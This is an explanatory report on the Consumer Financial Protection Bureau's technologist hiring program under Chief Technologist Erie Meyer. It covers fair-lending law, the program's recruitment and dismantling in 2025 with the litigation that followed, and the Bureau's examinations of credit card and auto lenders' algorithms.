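# Technologists at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: Erie Meyer and the hiring program, 2021 to 2025

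## The Bureau, its powers and its Chief Technologist

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, or the Bureau) is the US agency that oversees consumer finance, including mortgages, credit cards, student and payday loans, and debt collection. From 2021 to early 2025, under director Rohit Chopra, it hired engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers to work on its cases and policy alongside examiners and lawyers. The Bureau called these people technologists. Erie Meyer, its Chief Technologist, advised Chopra and led the Technologist Program, which began as a pilot in February 2022.

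Congress created the Bureau in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders had sold many home loans that borrowers could not repay, and responsibility for policing those lenders was split among several agencies, most of which had other priorities. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had proposed a single consumer agency in 2007. The Bureau opened on July 21, 2011. It sits inside the Federal Reserve, which supplies most of its money, and is run by one director. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, the president can dismiss that director without cause, so the Bureau's direction can change quickly. President Trump fired Chopra in February 2025, and the new leadership tried to remove most of the staff. A federal judge has put the mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director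 is confirmed*, 2026). In August 2026 the Bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became the latest acting director (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026).

### What the Bureau can do

Congress writes consumer finance laws in fairly general terms, and the Bureau fills in the detail through rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which binds every firm it covers unless a court strikes it down.

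In supervision, examiners regularly inspect a firm's records and systems, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, and can direct the firm to change its practices. The Bureau supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, as well as some other lenders, and the findings stay confidential. Enforcement begins when the Bureau suspects a violation. Its lawyers demand documents and testimony, and if the evidence supports the suspicion, the case ends in a lawsuit or a public order. In December 2021, for example, the Bureau fined the online lender LendUp $100,000 over deceptive marketing and fair lending violations, and LendUp had to stop making new loans.

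In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability, Public Safety, and the Role* (2026), from June 2026, Meyer compared a lawsuit to calling 911 and having a fire truck come to the house, and an examination to a smoke detector, which stays on while nothing is burning. The comparison is right about timing but leaves out secrecy, since a smoke detector alerts everyone in the house, whereas an examiner's finding normally reaches only the firm. This matters for judging the technologists because outsiders cannot read the files on much of their supervision work.

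The Bureau also takes complaints, passes each one to the company for an answer, and publishes many of them in a public database. Meyer told The Capitol Forum that the Bureau was on track to process 10 million complaints in 2026, compared with about 300,000 a year at the Federal Communications Commission, which has the next largest system. She said more than 98 percent are "settled" within two weeks, though a prompt answer need not mean a refund. Critics in Congress and the lending industry object that publishing raw complaints misleads readers and harms companies' reputations. For the Bureau's staff, complaints are useful mostly as leads. By Meyer's account, more than 99 percent of people who file have already gone to the company, so a cluster of complaints about one product is a reasonable sign that something is wrong with it.

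### The law on lending decisions

Most of the technologists' work on lending models came under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and a few other characteristics (Mayer Brown, 2026). For example, a lender breaks the law if it requires a married woman to get her husband's signature but lets a married man with the same income and credit record borrow alone. The Bureau implements the act through Regulation B, which covers both business and consumer credit at every stage of a loan, from application to collection (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

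Regulation B also entitles a rejected applicant to an adverse action notice, a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal. A lender that turns down a car loan applicant can give the reason "Income too low for the amount requested" if it is true, but not "You did not meet our internal standards." The duty is easy to meet when a loan officer works from a checklist. It is much harder when a model uses hundreds of inputs, because the lender must then work out which of them caused the rejection.

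Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face leads to worse outcomes for a protected group. For example, a hypothetical lender's model scores applicants higher for unbroken years with the same employer. Nobody at the lender means to disadvantage women, and the model has no field for sex. But women in the lender's market take more career breaks than men, so the model approves 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women.

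Until 2026 such a gap could put a lender in breach of ECOA under what Regulation B called the "effects test", though a gap alone was not enough. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. That defense failed if the lender could have met the need about as well by means that produced less disparity. Suppose the lender's analysts drop job tenure, add each applicant's record of paying rent on time, and retrain the model. It predicts defaults as accurately as before and now approves 58 of every 100 men and 54 of every 100 women. The retrained model is a less discriminatory alternative to the first one. Someone has to build the second model and compare the two to find this out, because the lender's policy manual is unlikely to reveal it.

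The effects test was in force throughout Meyer's time as Chief Technologist. The Bureau removed it in a rule issued on April 22, 2026, and declared that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeded, so it took effect on July 21, and the judge's schedule for written arguments runs to January 12, 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

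The dispute is largely about how to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lacks the usual wording about effects that courts have relied on to allow disparate-impact claims under other laws. For that reason, the Supreme Court may well side with the Bureau, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The old regulation relied on legislative history instead. Its drafters wrote in 1977 that Congress had intended an effects test, and the wording hardly changed until 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators all accepted that reading for 50 years.

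Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and software to lenders and expect to lose business. Banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their AI algorithms for accidental bias, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. That probably slightly overstates the old duty. The effects test gave lenders a strong reason to test by making them liable for unjustified results, but it did not require testing. The rule's main changes did not affect the adverse action notice, which lenders must still provide.

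A "dark pattern", a term from design, is an interface that a firm has built to get people to do what they did not intend. For example, a loan app might have a bright "Continue" button that also buys insurance and a faint gray link to decline the insurance.

### Meyer's route to the job

Meyer was on her high school's robotics team, but she told The Capitol Forum that the engineering schools she visited seemed to have little to do with the problems of people around her. She earned a journalism degree instead. Later she did technical work for a political campaign, and the candidate won and brought her into the Ohio Attorney General's office at the height of the financial crisis.

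The crisis reached Ohio earlier than other states and did more damage there, according to Duke University's *Susan Choe*, an oral history with the former head of consumer protection at the Ohio attorney general's office. Richard Cordray became attorney general in 2009. He helped start a multi-state effort against predatory lending and investigated "robo-signing", in which mortgage companies' staff signed foreclosure papers without checking them, according to Duke University's *Richard Cordray*. Meyer set up a digital team in the office, led user research and launched the state government's first open-source website, according to ITIF's *Erie Meyer*, a 2014 biography from a Washington think tank. She has recalled that even ten complaints on one topic were huge news there.

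Cordray became the Bureau's first director, and Meyer joined the team that launched it in 2011. She helped build the Bureau's system for collecting consumer complaints and then helped publish the data, while other people investigated the firms.

By 2014 she was at the White House, advising the US Chief Technology Officer on open data. That year she helped start the US Digital Service, a unit that brought software specialists into government to repair public services. The trade outlet MeriTalk places her on the team that helped launch it. *Erie Meyer*, a biography from Columbia's Center for Law and the Economy, where she is now a fellow, credits her with co-founding it and writing its first line of code. The two accounts are compatible, but the biography gives her more credit.

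Meyer moved into law enforcement on June 11, 2018, when she joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law across most of the economy. Chopra was then an FTC commissioner and had himself worked at the Bureau in its early years. He hired Meyer to help his office understand technology's role in the markets it dealt with, and was apparently the first commissioner to create such a post, according to a press report reproduced in ProPublica's *Erie K. Meyer*. When Lina Khan became FTC chair in June 2021, she made Meyer the agency's chief technologist, according to Sisco's *New FTC Chair Lina Khan Appoints Antitrust Chief, Other Key Staffers*.

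Meyer held that post for about four months. The Senate confirmed Chopra as director of the Bureau on September 30, 2021, by 50 votes to 48. In a letter on taking office on October 12, he wrote that "we must anticipate emerging risks so we can act before a crisis", as quoted in *Chopra takes CFPB reins; taps senior staff* from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors. On October 13, the CFPB announced four senior appointments, including Meyer as Chief Technologist.

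It is unclear whether Meyer was the Bureau's first chief technologist. The CFPB did not describe her as the first when it announced her appointment. MeriTalk called her the "next" chief technologist, which suggests she had a predecessor, but it named none and may have used the word loosely.

### Why the Bureau wanted technologists

The usual account, which is roughly right, is that a staff made up mainly of lawyers and economists faced lenders with complex models and technology companies moving into payments. The Bureau had also employed designers and engineers since its launch, Meyer among them, but they mostly worked on its website, complaint system and other digital products. Meyer and Chopra thought it had too few technical people working on cases. The size of the shortage is hard to judge because the Bureau's recruiting material gave no breakdown of existing staff by training.

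Meyer gave the reasons for hiring technologists in *Technologists wanted*, a 2022 CFPB notice inviting applications. She wrote that technology giants were trying to expand into currency and payments, and that algorithms were making more of the decisions in people's financial lives. People with design backgrounds would help detect dark patterns. Product managers and data specialists would study business models that "rely on surveillance rather than service delivery" and the data behind them, so that the Bureau could apply the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to them. Software engineers would deal with the "rickety mainframes" that she said too many financial institutions still ran on, and would help hold firms to account when failing systems harmed customers.

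The case for the data specialists looks strongest, because the law created the need for them. An examiner has to compare an adverse action notice with what the model did to know whether the notice gives the true reasons, and may have to train a less discriminatory alternative to know whether one exists. A lawyer can frame either question but will usually need help to answer it. A lawyer can see a misleading screen as well as anyone, so the case for designers rests more on their knowledge of how firms test such screens and what records the testing leaves.

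Other regulators had the same shortage of technologists. When Meyer left the FTC for the Bureau, Digiday reported that the FTC had lost its top technologist as it took aim at tech giants. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who had earlier worked in the FTC's technology research office, told Digiday that the agency had struggled for years to hire technologists.

Chopra and Meyer gave much the same reasons in March 2024, in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer*. They wrote that firms were adopting data-intensive practices at every stage of consumer finance, from marketing and loan origination to credit reporting and collections, and again pointed to large technology conglomerates entering the market. Neither the statement nor the 2022 notice cited a case that the Bureau had lost, or an examination that had gone wrong, because it lacked an engineer. Chopra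 and Meyer were arguing mostly from where they thought the market was heading, as one would expect from a director who wanted to act before a crisis, but this leaves the size of the original problem largely a matter of their judgment.

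## Recruiting, placing and keeping technologists

### The pilot and the 2022 expansion

The February 2022 pilot placed data scientists in the Bureau's supervision and enforcement teams. In July the Bureau opened the Technologist Program to designers, product managers and engineers. It wanted to add about 25 people, according to Nextgov's *CFPB expands technologist hiring program*. The CFPB's notice of the expansion, published under Meyer's name, gave no results from the pilot. Few investigations finish in five months, so Chopra and Meyer probably decided to expand before they could learn much from the pilot.

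The jobs were for two years, with a possible extension to four, and people could do them from anywhere in the US. The duties in the table come from CFPB's *Hiring technologists to protect consumers*, a guide for other agencies that want to set up a similar program, and the salaries come from Nextgov.

| Level | Main duties | Salary range, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Associate technologist | Does investigative research in a small mixed team | $112,154–$170,560 |
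| Program technologist | Helps lead small investigative teams and monitors new entrants to the market | $117,876–$214,923 |
| Senior technologist | Acts as a principal technical expert and supports the other technologists | $138,502–$240,000 |

These salaries were high for the government. Nextgov explained that most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, a standard scale, but the Bureau's Federal Reserve funding lets it pay more. In 2021 a group of Senate Republicans had proposed moving the Bureau down to the standard scale. Senior engineers at large technology firms can earn well above $240,000, so the Bureau was still asking some recruits to take a pay cut.

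Fixed terms suited people who wanted to work in government temporarily, and they let the Bureau change its mix of skills as markets changed. But a large investigation can outlast a two-year contract, and a technologist who leaves halfway through takes most of the team's knowledge of the firm's systems with them.

### One application for several agencies

In 2024 the Bureau began recruiting for other agencies, including the Justice Department, the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the housing department. According to CFPB's *Public Interest Tech Jobs*, applicants each sent the Bureau one federal resume. Those with the required experience took a skills test, and those who did well enough became candidates for jobs at all the participating agencies. The first posting, for supervisory senior technologists, closed on May 28, 2024, and the Bureau planned a second that summer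 for program technologists.

The main advantage is that an agency with one vacancy does not have to design and mark its own test, which it may lack the technical staff to do. A good candidate the Bureau has no room for can also go to the FTC without starting again. But the agencies end up competing for the same few people at the top of the list, and the agencies that pay less will tend to lose. It is unclear how many people the agencies hired this way.

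The Bureau's own total is also uncertain. The best figure comes from the day the team lost its jobs in February 2025. Feiner reported in The Verge, in *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted*, that around 20 technologists received notices. The news site Context reported up to 20, and Meyer told Context that this was all or very nearly all of the team. The team at that point was therefore somewhat smaller than the 25 people the Bureau had set out to add. The Bureau may have hired more than that over three years, since some of the first recruits could have left when their two years ended.

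A lack of applicants probably did not limit the number of technologists. Meyer said in October 2025 that every time she posted a job of this kind she got "like a thousand job applicants" (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, 2025, *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson*, podcast). She was giving a round number from memory about her whole career, and the Bureau's recruiting notices contain no counts to check it against. The figure is believable for a remote job with a public purpose and a salary of up to $240,000. But a thousand applicants may include only a handful who can read a lender's source code and explain it to a lawyer. If Meyer's figure is even roughly right, the likelier obstacles were screening, turnover and the number of positions.

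### Where the technologists sat

Meyer led the program, but most technologists did not report to her. According to the CFPB guide, senior technologists reported to the heads of Supervision and Enforcement, and the other technologists reported to the senior ones and worked inside case teams. All of them met regularly with Meyer as one cohort to share unfinished work and get help. Designers in the program also met with the designers who built the Bureau's website, who could review their work. The guide advises agencies not to expect technologists to know consumer finance law or particular markets, and to pair them with people who do.

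According to the guide, senior technologists reported to the division heads "to signal the importance of technical expertise". This probably also let senior technologists in Enforcement suggest cases, and not only help with ones that lawyers had already chosen, because the head of Enforcement has a large say in which investigations go ahead and who works on them.

A separate technology office that took requests from case teams was the obvious alternative, but lawyers could send it a request only if they knew they had a technical question. Meyer told Sherman and colleagues about a case, at an agency she did not name, in which the fine depended on how many people had seen a web page. The lawyers thought that even the company could not know the number. Meyer opened the developer tools in her browser and showed them that the site was running analytics software. Because the lawyers had believed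 there was nothing to find, they would not have sent a request to a technology office or hired an expert.

Embedding also had drawbacks. The Bureau had authorized 777 permanent positions in Supervision and Enforcement for fiscal 2025, according to *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, a staffing memo by the Bureau's deputy director, Gradler (2026). With 20 technologists, that is about one for every 39 positions, so many teams must have gone without. A team's only data scientist also had nobody at hand to catch mistakes in an analysis, and the cohort meetings could only partly make up for that. A central office would have been better at building shared tools and keeping knowledge when someone's term ended. But embedding was probably the better choice for a group of 20, because the hard part was noticing the technical questions.

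Outside experts remain useful for rare specialties and for testifying in court, where a judge may give more weight to someone who does not work for the agency. Meyer said, without giving figures, that for everything else "having technologists in-house is cheaper, I promise." Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who had worked at the Justice Department, said on the same podcast that she had saved the government a lot of money compared with what it paid her, but she gave no figures either.

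A rough calculation suggests that employing a technologist is cheaper than hiring an outside expert if there is steady work. A senior technologist at the top of the 2022 range cost $240,000 a year. If benefits and overheads bring that to $320,000, and an outside expert charges $500 an hour, the employee is cheaper once the Bureau needs more than 640 hours a year, or 16 weeks of full-time work. The Bureau would easily need that much from someone embedded in case teams, but not from a specialist in an unusual database needed for one case. The program was a small expense either way. Twenty people at the top of the range would have cost $4.8 million in salary, less than 1 percent of the $526.4 million the Bureau budgeted for pay in fiscal 2025.

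### February 2025

President Trump fired Chopra on February 1, 2025, and on February 7 he made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acting head of the Bureau. The same day, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gained access to the Bureau's computer systems, according to American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* (2025). Meyer also resigned that day. She was a political appointee, and she told Feiner she was surprised that the new leadership had not already asked her to leave.

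The heads of Supervision and Enforcement resigned within days. The program had depended on them and Meyer, so it had lost all its leaders before the technologists were fired.

The firings came in two rounds. On February 11, the Bureau dismissed about 70 employees who were still on probation, which typically lasts two years there, and told them their skills did not match its needs, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reportedly terminates 70 employees, including enforcement attorneys* (2025). The Bureau fired the technologists in the second round. Just after 7 p.m. on February 13, more than 100 people received an email with the subject line "Termination of Temporary/Excepted Appointment", American Banker reported. The email went to everyone on a temporary or fixed-term contract, including special advisers, fellows and financial analysts, and cited Trump's executive order on DOGE. One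 technologist lost access to work email and chat about 20 minutes before the notice arrived, according to Feiner.

The technologists lost their jobs because they were on fixed-term contracts. Some of the newer ones were probably on probation too, but the Bureau had drawn up the February 13 list by type of appointment. This made the dismissals quick, because nobody had to assess each person's work or give an individual reason. It did not necessarily make them lawful, because the Bureau was ending the contracts early instead of letting them run out. The email told recipients that they could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The White House had fired the head of that board the day before.

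Permanent contracts might have kept the technologists in their jobs only two months longer. In April the Bureau sent layoff notices to about 1,400 of its roughly 1,700 staff, according to *DOGE*, a timeline by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project. Vought had already canceled 150 contracts by mid-February, American Banker reported, including those of outside expert witnesses due to testify in cases heading for trial.

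### The lawsuit and Meyer's declarations

The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the Bureau's staff, and other plaintiffs sued Vought. On February 14 the government agreed to pause firings, and the judge put the agreement into an order, Context reported.

Meyer gave evidence for the union's side that day. In *Second Declaration of Erie Meyer* (2025), she warned that 12 years of records could be "irretrievably lost", including complaints, examination files and evidence from enforcement cases. She knew first-hand what the databases held and what the Bureau used them for. But she had left a week earlier, and she relied on press reports and people inside the Bureau for her claim that someone was about to delete the databases. Her statement that the leadership intended to fire "massive numbers" of staff over the weekend was also second-hand.

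The judge ordered the Bureau to hold off on deleting any data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Halts CFPB Action After Alleged Plans to Delete Database* (2025). Courts issue orders like this to keep things as they are while they establish the facts, so the order does not confirm a plan to delete anything. Meyer's warning was still worth acting on, because a short delay did the Bureau little harm and deleted records might have been impossible to recover.

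On February 28 Meyer filed another declaration about 32 cybersecurity contracts that the Bureau had canceled. Insurance Journal reported that they covered work such as scanning for vulnerabilities, testing defenses and analyzing security logs. This evidence was firmer because DOGE itself had posted some of the canceled contracts online. Meyer argued that the cancellations raised "serious questions" about whether the Bureau was taking the steps needed to obey the data order. This was an inference, since losing a contract for log analysis makes missing records harder to notice but does not show that any are missing.

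A federal watchdog's audit in October 2026 partly supports Meyer on security. It found that the Bureau had failed to fix serious weaknesses promptly or keep consistent track of its data, and that staff losses had made its systems harder to protect, according to Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*. But the audit blamed staff losses, while Meyer had pointed to contracts.

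The fight over layoffs lasted much longer than the one over data. The judge issued an injunction against the layoffs in March 2025. In April the appeals court said the Bureau could lay people off only after a "particularized assessment", Fortune reported. Vought sent the 1,400 notices within days, and the judge stopped them on April 18.

A panel of the appeals court threw out the injunction in August but delayed the effect of its decision. In December the full court canceled the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a January report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The appeals court upheld the injunction in June 2026, according to Berry's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (2026). It left a newer, smaller layoff plan for the district judge to review first,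 according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

### The case for the cuts

The administration makes its fullest argument in Gradler's memo of March 2026, which proposed that newer plan. The plan would keep 556 employees. GAO counts this as a 67 percent cut from the positions authorized for 2025, but many employees had already left. The plan would remove about half of the 1,174 who were still there in March.

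The argument is partly about money, because in July 2025 Congress lowered the limit on what the Bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve, to $466.8 million for fiscal 2026. The Bureau's 2025 budget had been $806.4 million, and Gradler wrote that obeying the law without cutting staff was "mathematically impossible". The Bureau did have to save a good deal, but the memo's figures suggest that the plan cut more than the limit required. The Bureau would have needed $268.6 million for the second half of the fiscal year without layoffs, and $181.1 million with them. A rough even split of the annual limit would have allowed $233.4 million for that half, so the limit accounts for about 40 percent of the saving from layoffs. In court the CFPB (2026) made a weaker claim, that it expected "some" layoffs to be necessary by the last quarter of 2026.

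The rest is policy, as Gradler openly acknowledged. The memo says that Chopra expanded the enforcement function by about 60 percent and used it to pursue novel legal theories. Under the new priorities, the Bureau would focus on fraud with identifiable victims and on intentional discrimination, and would no longer bring fair lending cases based on statistical evidence alone. An agency with those priorities has much less use for data scientists who compare lending models. The plan would keep 77 of 350 people in Supervision and 50 of 137 in Enforcement, the two divisions where the technologists worked.

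Democrats reject the premise. At a House hearing in July 2026, Maxine Waters said the Bureau had returned billions of dollars to consumers before Vought arrived and that he had blocked money owed to people who had been harmed. According to Orrick (2026), Vought replied that the dropped cases had rested on theories that went beyond the Bureau's legal authority. Neither the memo nor the February 2025 email said that the technologists had done poor work.

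### Staffing to December 2026

In October 2025, Meyer told Sherman and colleagues that technologists were still at the Bureau, after being "fired, unfired, fired, unfired" several times. She added that, as she understood the court records, they were not being allowed to do work such as supervising big technology companies. She had left eight months earlier, so this account is also second-hand, but it fits the sequence of notices and court orders.

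It is unclear how many technologists remain. Gradler's count of authorized positions omits them because it excludes fixed-term jobs. Their contracts have also been expiring, regardless of what the courts decided about layoffs. Someone who joined in the autumn of 2022 and received the full extension would have reached the four-year limit in the autumn of 2026. Unless the Bureau has renewed or replaced people, the group is probably much smaller than 20.

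*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a second GAO report, published on December 1, 2026, found that 679 people, almost 40 percent of the Bureau's staff, retired or resigned between January 2025 and July 2026. The Bureau has also closed 83 percent of the examinations it had under way. It used to begin between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year but has begun one since it set its new priorities, so any technologists who remain have few cases to work on.

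The freeze on mass layoffs comes from an agreement between the Bureau and the union, which a judge approved in July, Berry reported. The next decision on staffing will fall to a director whom the Senate has yet to confirm. Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, is a Capital One executive who was the Bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. He told senators he had an "open mind" about how many workers the Bureau needs, according to Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*. The Senate Banking Committee approved him 13 to 11 on September 17, with no date set for a full Senate vote, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Even a director who wanted the technologists back would have to recruit under the lower funding limit, and candidates would know what happened to the last group.

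### Moves to the states

Some of the demand for technologists has shifted to the states. Meyer estimated in October 2025 that "20, maybe" state attorneys general had technical staff, and called the growth very impressive. Her loose count included investigators who happened to have a technical background. She and Edelson had just published a toolkit to help state enforcers hire and use technologists.

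Former Bureau officials are moving to the states as well. In July 2026 Christopher Peterson, a law professor and former senior adviser at the Bureau, was New Jersey's nominee to lead its consumer affairs office. *Ex-CFPB official nominated to lead NJ consumer affairs* (Berry, 2026) describes him as the latest such hire by a Democratic state stepping up consumer protection. He is not a technologist, and there is little evidence that the Bureau's engineers and data scientists have also moved to state governments.

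The states are unlikely to replace what the Bureau had. Meyer said that in many states a single person leads all the work on consumer protection and privacy. One of the technologists who lost their jobs told Feiner that consumers could take complaints to their state attorney general, but that those offices "just don't have the same capacity."

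## Examining lending algorithms and investigating firms

The best public record of the technologists' casework is CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on advanced technologies published on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. The series summarizes findings from the Bureau's confidential examinations without naming firms. It refers to "institutions" in the plural even where a finding may concern only one, so it is unclear how many credit card and auto lenders this edition covers.

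### The credit card examinations

The exam teams first compared approvals and prices across groups and found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants. Card lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so the teams probably estimated it from surnames and addresses, as fair lending analysts usually do. These estimates are often wrong about individuals, so they are better for detecting a large gap than for measuring its exact size.

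A gap like this may come from the scoring model, the lender's choice of cutoff, or differences in debts and incomes that would affect any sensible model's scores. So the teams looked at the models next. Some models contributed to disparities in several card products, particularly for Black applicants, and the way the lenders had developed or implemented them seemed to explain part of that contribution. The Bureau published no figures for the gaps or for how much the models contributed to them.

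The teams then built alternative models with open-source debiasing tools, which automatically retrain a model to narrow the gaps between groups. Such a tool might give some past borrowers more weight in the training data, or drop an input that adds little. The teams kept the lender's credit strategy, its machine learning algorithm and its "external configuration variables", which are probably the settings a developer chooses before training. This made the comparison fair, because if a team had also switched to a better algorithm, the lender could have said that the improvement came from the algorithm and that it would have to rebuild its systems to get it.

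For most of the models, the teams found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original. The Bureau did not say how it measured predictive performance or how large a drop it would still consider comparable.

The Bureau directed the lenders to run their own searches for alternative models, but did not order them to adopt the ones its teams had built. It also told them to record what business need each model served, what benchmark showed that the model met that need, how each alternative affected accuracy, and why they chose the model they did. By January 2025 the lenders had begun to set up search processes, but the Bureau did not report that any had replaced a model.

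### An invented example

The figures below are invented. A lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and compares its current model with an alternative.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 600 | 590 |
| Approved in group B | 420 | 490 |
| Ratio of B to A | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.775 |
| Expected defaults | 51 of 1,020 loans | 56 of 1,080 loans |

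AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen past borrower who repaid a higher score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The alternative model ranks 775 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly, compared with 780 for the current model.

If the lender wants to keep the current model, it has to explain why those five pairs matter enough to justify the wider gap. Profit would be a better explanation than AUC alone, because AUC covers the whole range of scores and the lender's decisions depend on people near the cutoff. The alternative adds 55 loans that borrowers repay and five that they do not. If each repaid loan earns $400, the alternative makes more money unless a default costs the lender more than $4,400. A lender that typically loses $6,000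 on a default would therefore have a real argument for its current model.

The comparison also makes the alternative model look slightly better than it is, because that model approves 60 more people in total. A lender with a fixed amount to lend would have to raise the cutoff, and should compare the two models again at the same number of loans.

### Auto lenders

Some of the auto lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs, many of them not traditionally used in lending. The worry is that an input can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for race or another protected characteristic. Checking each input separately would not be enough, because two inputs that look harmless alone may form a proxy together, and a thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs.

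The examiners found that the lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs for this risk before using them in a model. The lenders had identified which inputs best predicted protected characteristics, but had no clear evidence of a business reason for using them. They kept any input that their analysis showed contributed to accuracy, without considering how much. This finding is the easiest to defend, because a lender cannot tell what it would lose by dropping an input without knowing how much the input contributes. The Bureau told the lenders to review inputs before using them and to check for less discriminatory alternatives.

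The examiners also looked at adverse action notices. When a model is too complex to read directly, lenders often work backward from the score. One method replaces each of the applicant's inputs with a typical value, one at a time, and records how much the score rises. The inputs with the largest effects become the reasons in the notice. This method can give misleading reasons when inputs overlap. Suppose an applicant's heavy debts show up in 12 inputs. The method may spread the effect of the debts over all 12 and list a recent change of address as the top reason, and the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing.

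The lenders had not validated that their methods produced accurate reasons, and the Bureau directed them to do so. One test is to change the factor named in the notice and run the model again. If the notice lists high debts as a reason, lowering the debts should raise the score. The lenders sent in reports on this work, and the exam team was still reviewing them in January 2025.

The Bureau had already published its view of the law in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for an adverse decision even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) states that a lender may not tick the closest item on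 the checklist of reasons in the Bureau's sample forms if that item does not accurately describe why the model turned the applicant down.

### Objections to required searches

The effects test did not itself require testing, so lenders could object that the Bureau was using examinations to create a duty without rulemaking. *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a post on the industry law blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, hints at this objection by listing active searching among the things the Bureau "asserted" that lenders must do. The bloggers also said they knew of no one in the industry who had claimed the "advanced technology" exception that the Bureau rejected.

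The reply is that the Bureau gave these directions to particular lenders after finding disparities and weak controls, and that supervision is meant to get firms to fix weak controls. That seems right for the lenders it examined but is less convincing for other lenders, who had to guess whether the same standard applied to them. Another law firm blog, Financial Services Perspectives, called the findings "critical industry reminders" in *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025).

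A search also has no natural end, because a developer can always train one more model, and automated tools make this easy. The Bureau asked for searches "commensurate with the entity's size and risk profile" but didn't specify how many candidates were needed or how much loss of accuracy was acceptable, so a lender could not be sure that it had done enough. A published threshold would have helped, although lenders would probably have stopped searching as soon as they reached it.

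Another difficulty is that a lender knows only whether the people it approved repaid. In the invented example, the alternative model approves at least 70 people in group B whom the current model turned down, and the lender has no repayment record for any of them. The 56 expected defaults are therefore partly a guess, and if the guess is too low, some of the people the change was meant to help will end up with debts they cannot pay. A lender can test the estimate by first approving a small number of these applicants and seeing how many repay, which is slow but not very expensive.

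The most serious legal objection is that lenders would have to consider race to reduce racial gaps. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes this argument against a New Jersey rule on disparate impact, which it says pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). Defenders of searches can reply that the lender uses group data only to test its models, and that the chosen model treats two applicants with the same inputs identically, whatever their race.

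That reply works well when a lender drops an input that predicts race and adds almost nothing to accuracy, since there was little reason to use it. It works less well when a tool trains the model toward a smaller racial gap, because race then helps shape the model even though it is not an input. In the example, group A also loses ten approvals. The Bureau's exam teams used debiasing tools, the kind of method more open to challenge.

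### What became of the circulars and the effects test

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with other guidance documents, for a total of 67 by the count in NCLC (2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) gives the same reasons for all the withdrawals: the Bureau now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and firms had no strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding. The notice does not criticize either circular specifically, and it describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

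The withdrawal had a limited effect because the official commentary on Regulation B still required the reasons in a notice to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that gives false reasons still breaks the law, and NCLC advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. However, lenders have less reason to fear action by the Bureau.

The change to disparate impact was much bigger. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Bureau proposed removing the effects test in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement by the spring of 2026, before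 the new rule took effect, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Since July 21, 2026, the Bureau has had no rule that lets it direct a lender to search for less discriminatory alternatives. It is unclear what happened to its earlier directions. The auto lenders' new policies were still under review in January 2025, and the Bureau has since closed most of its open examinations, so those reviews may never have finished.

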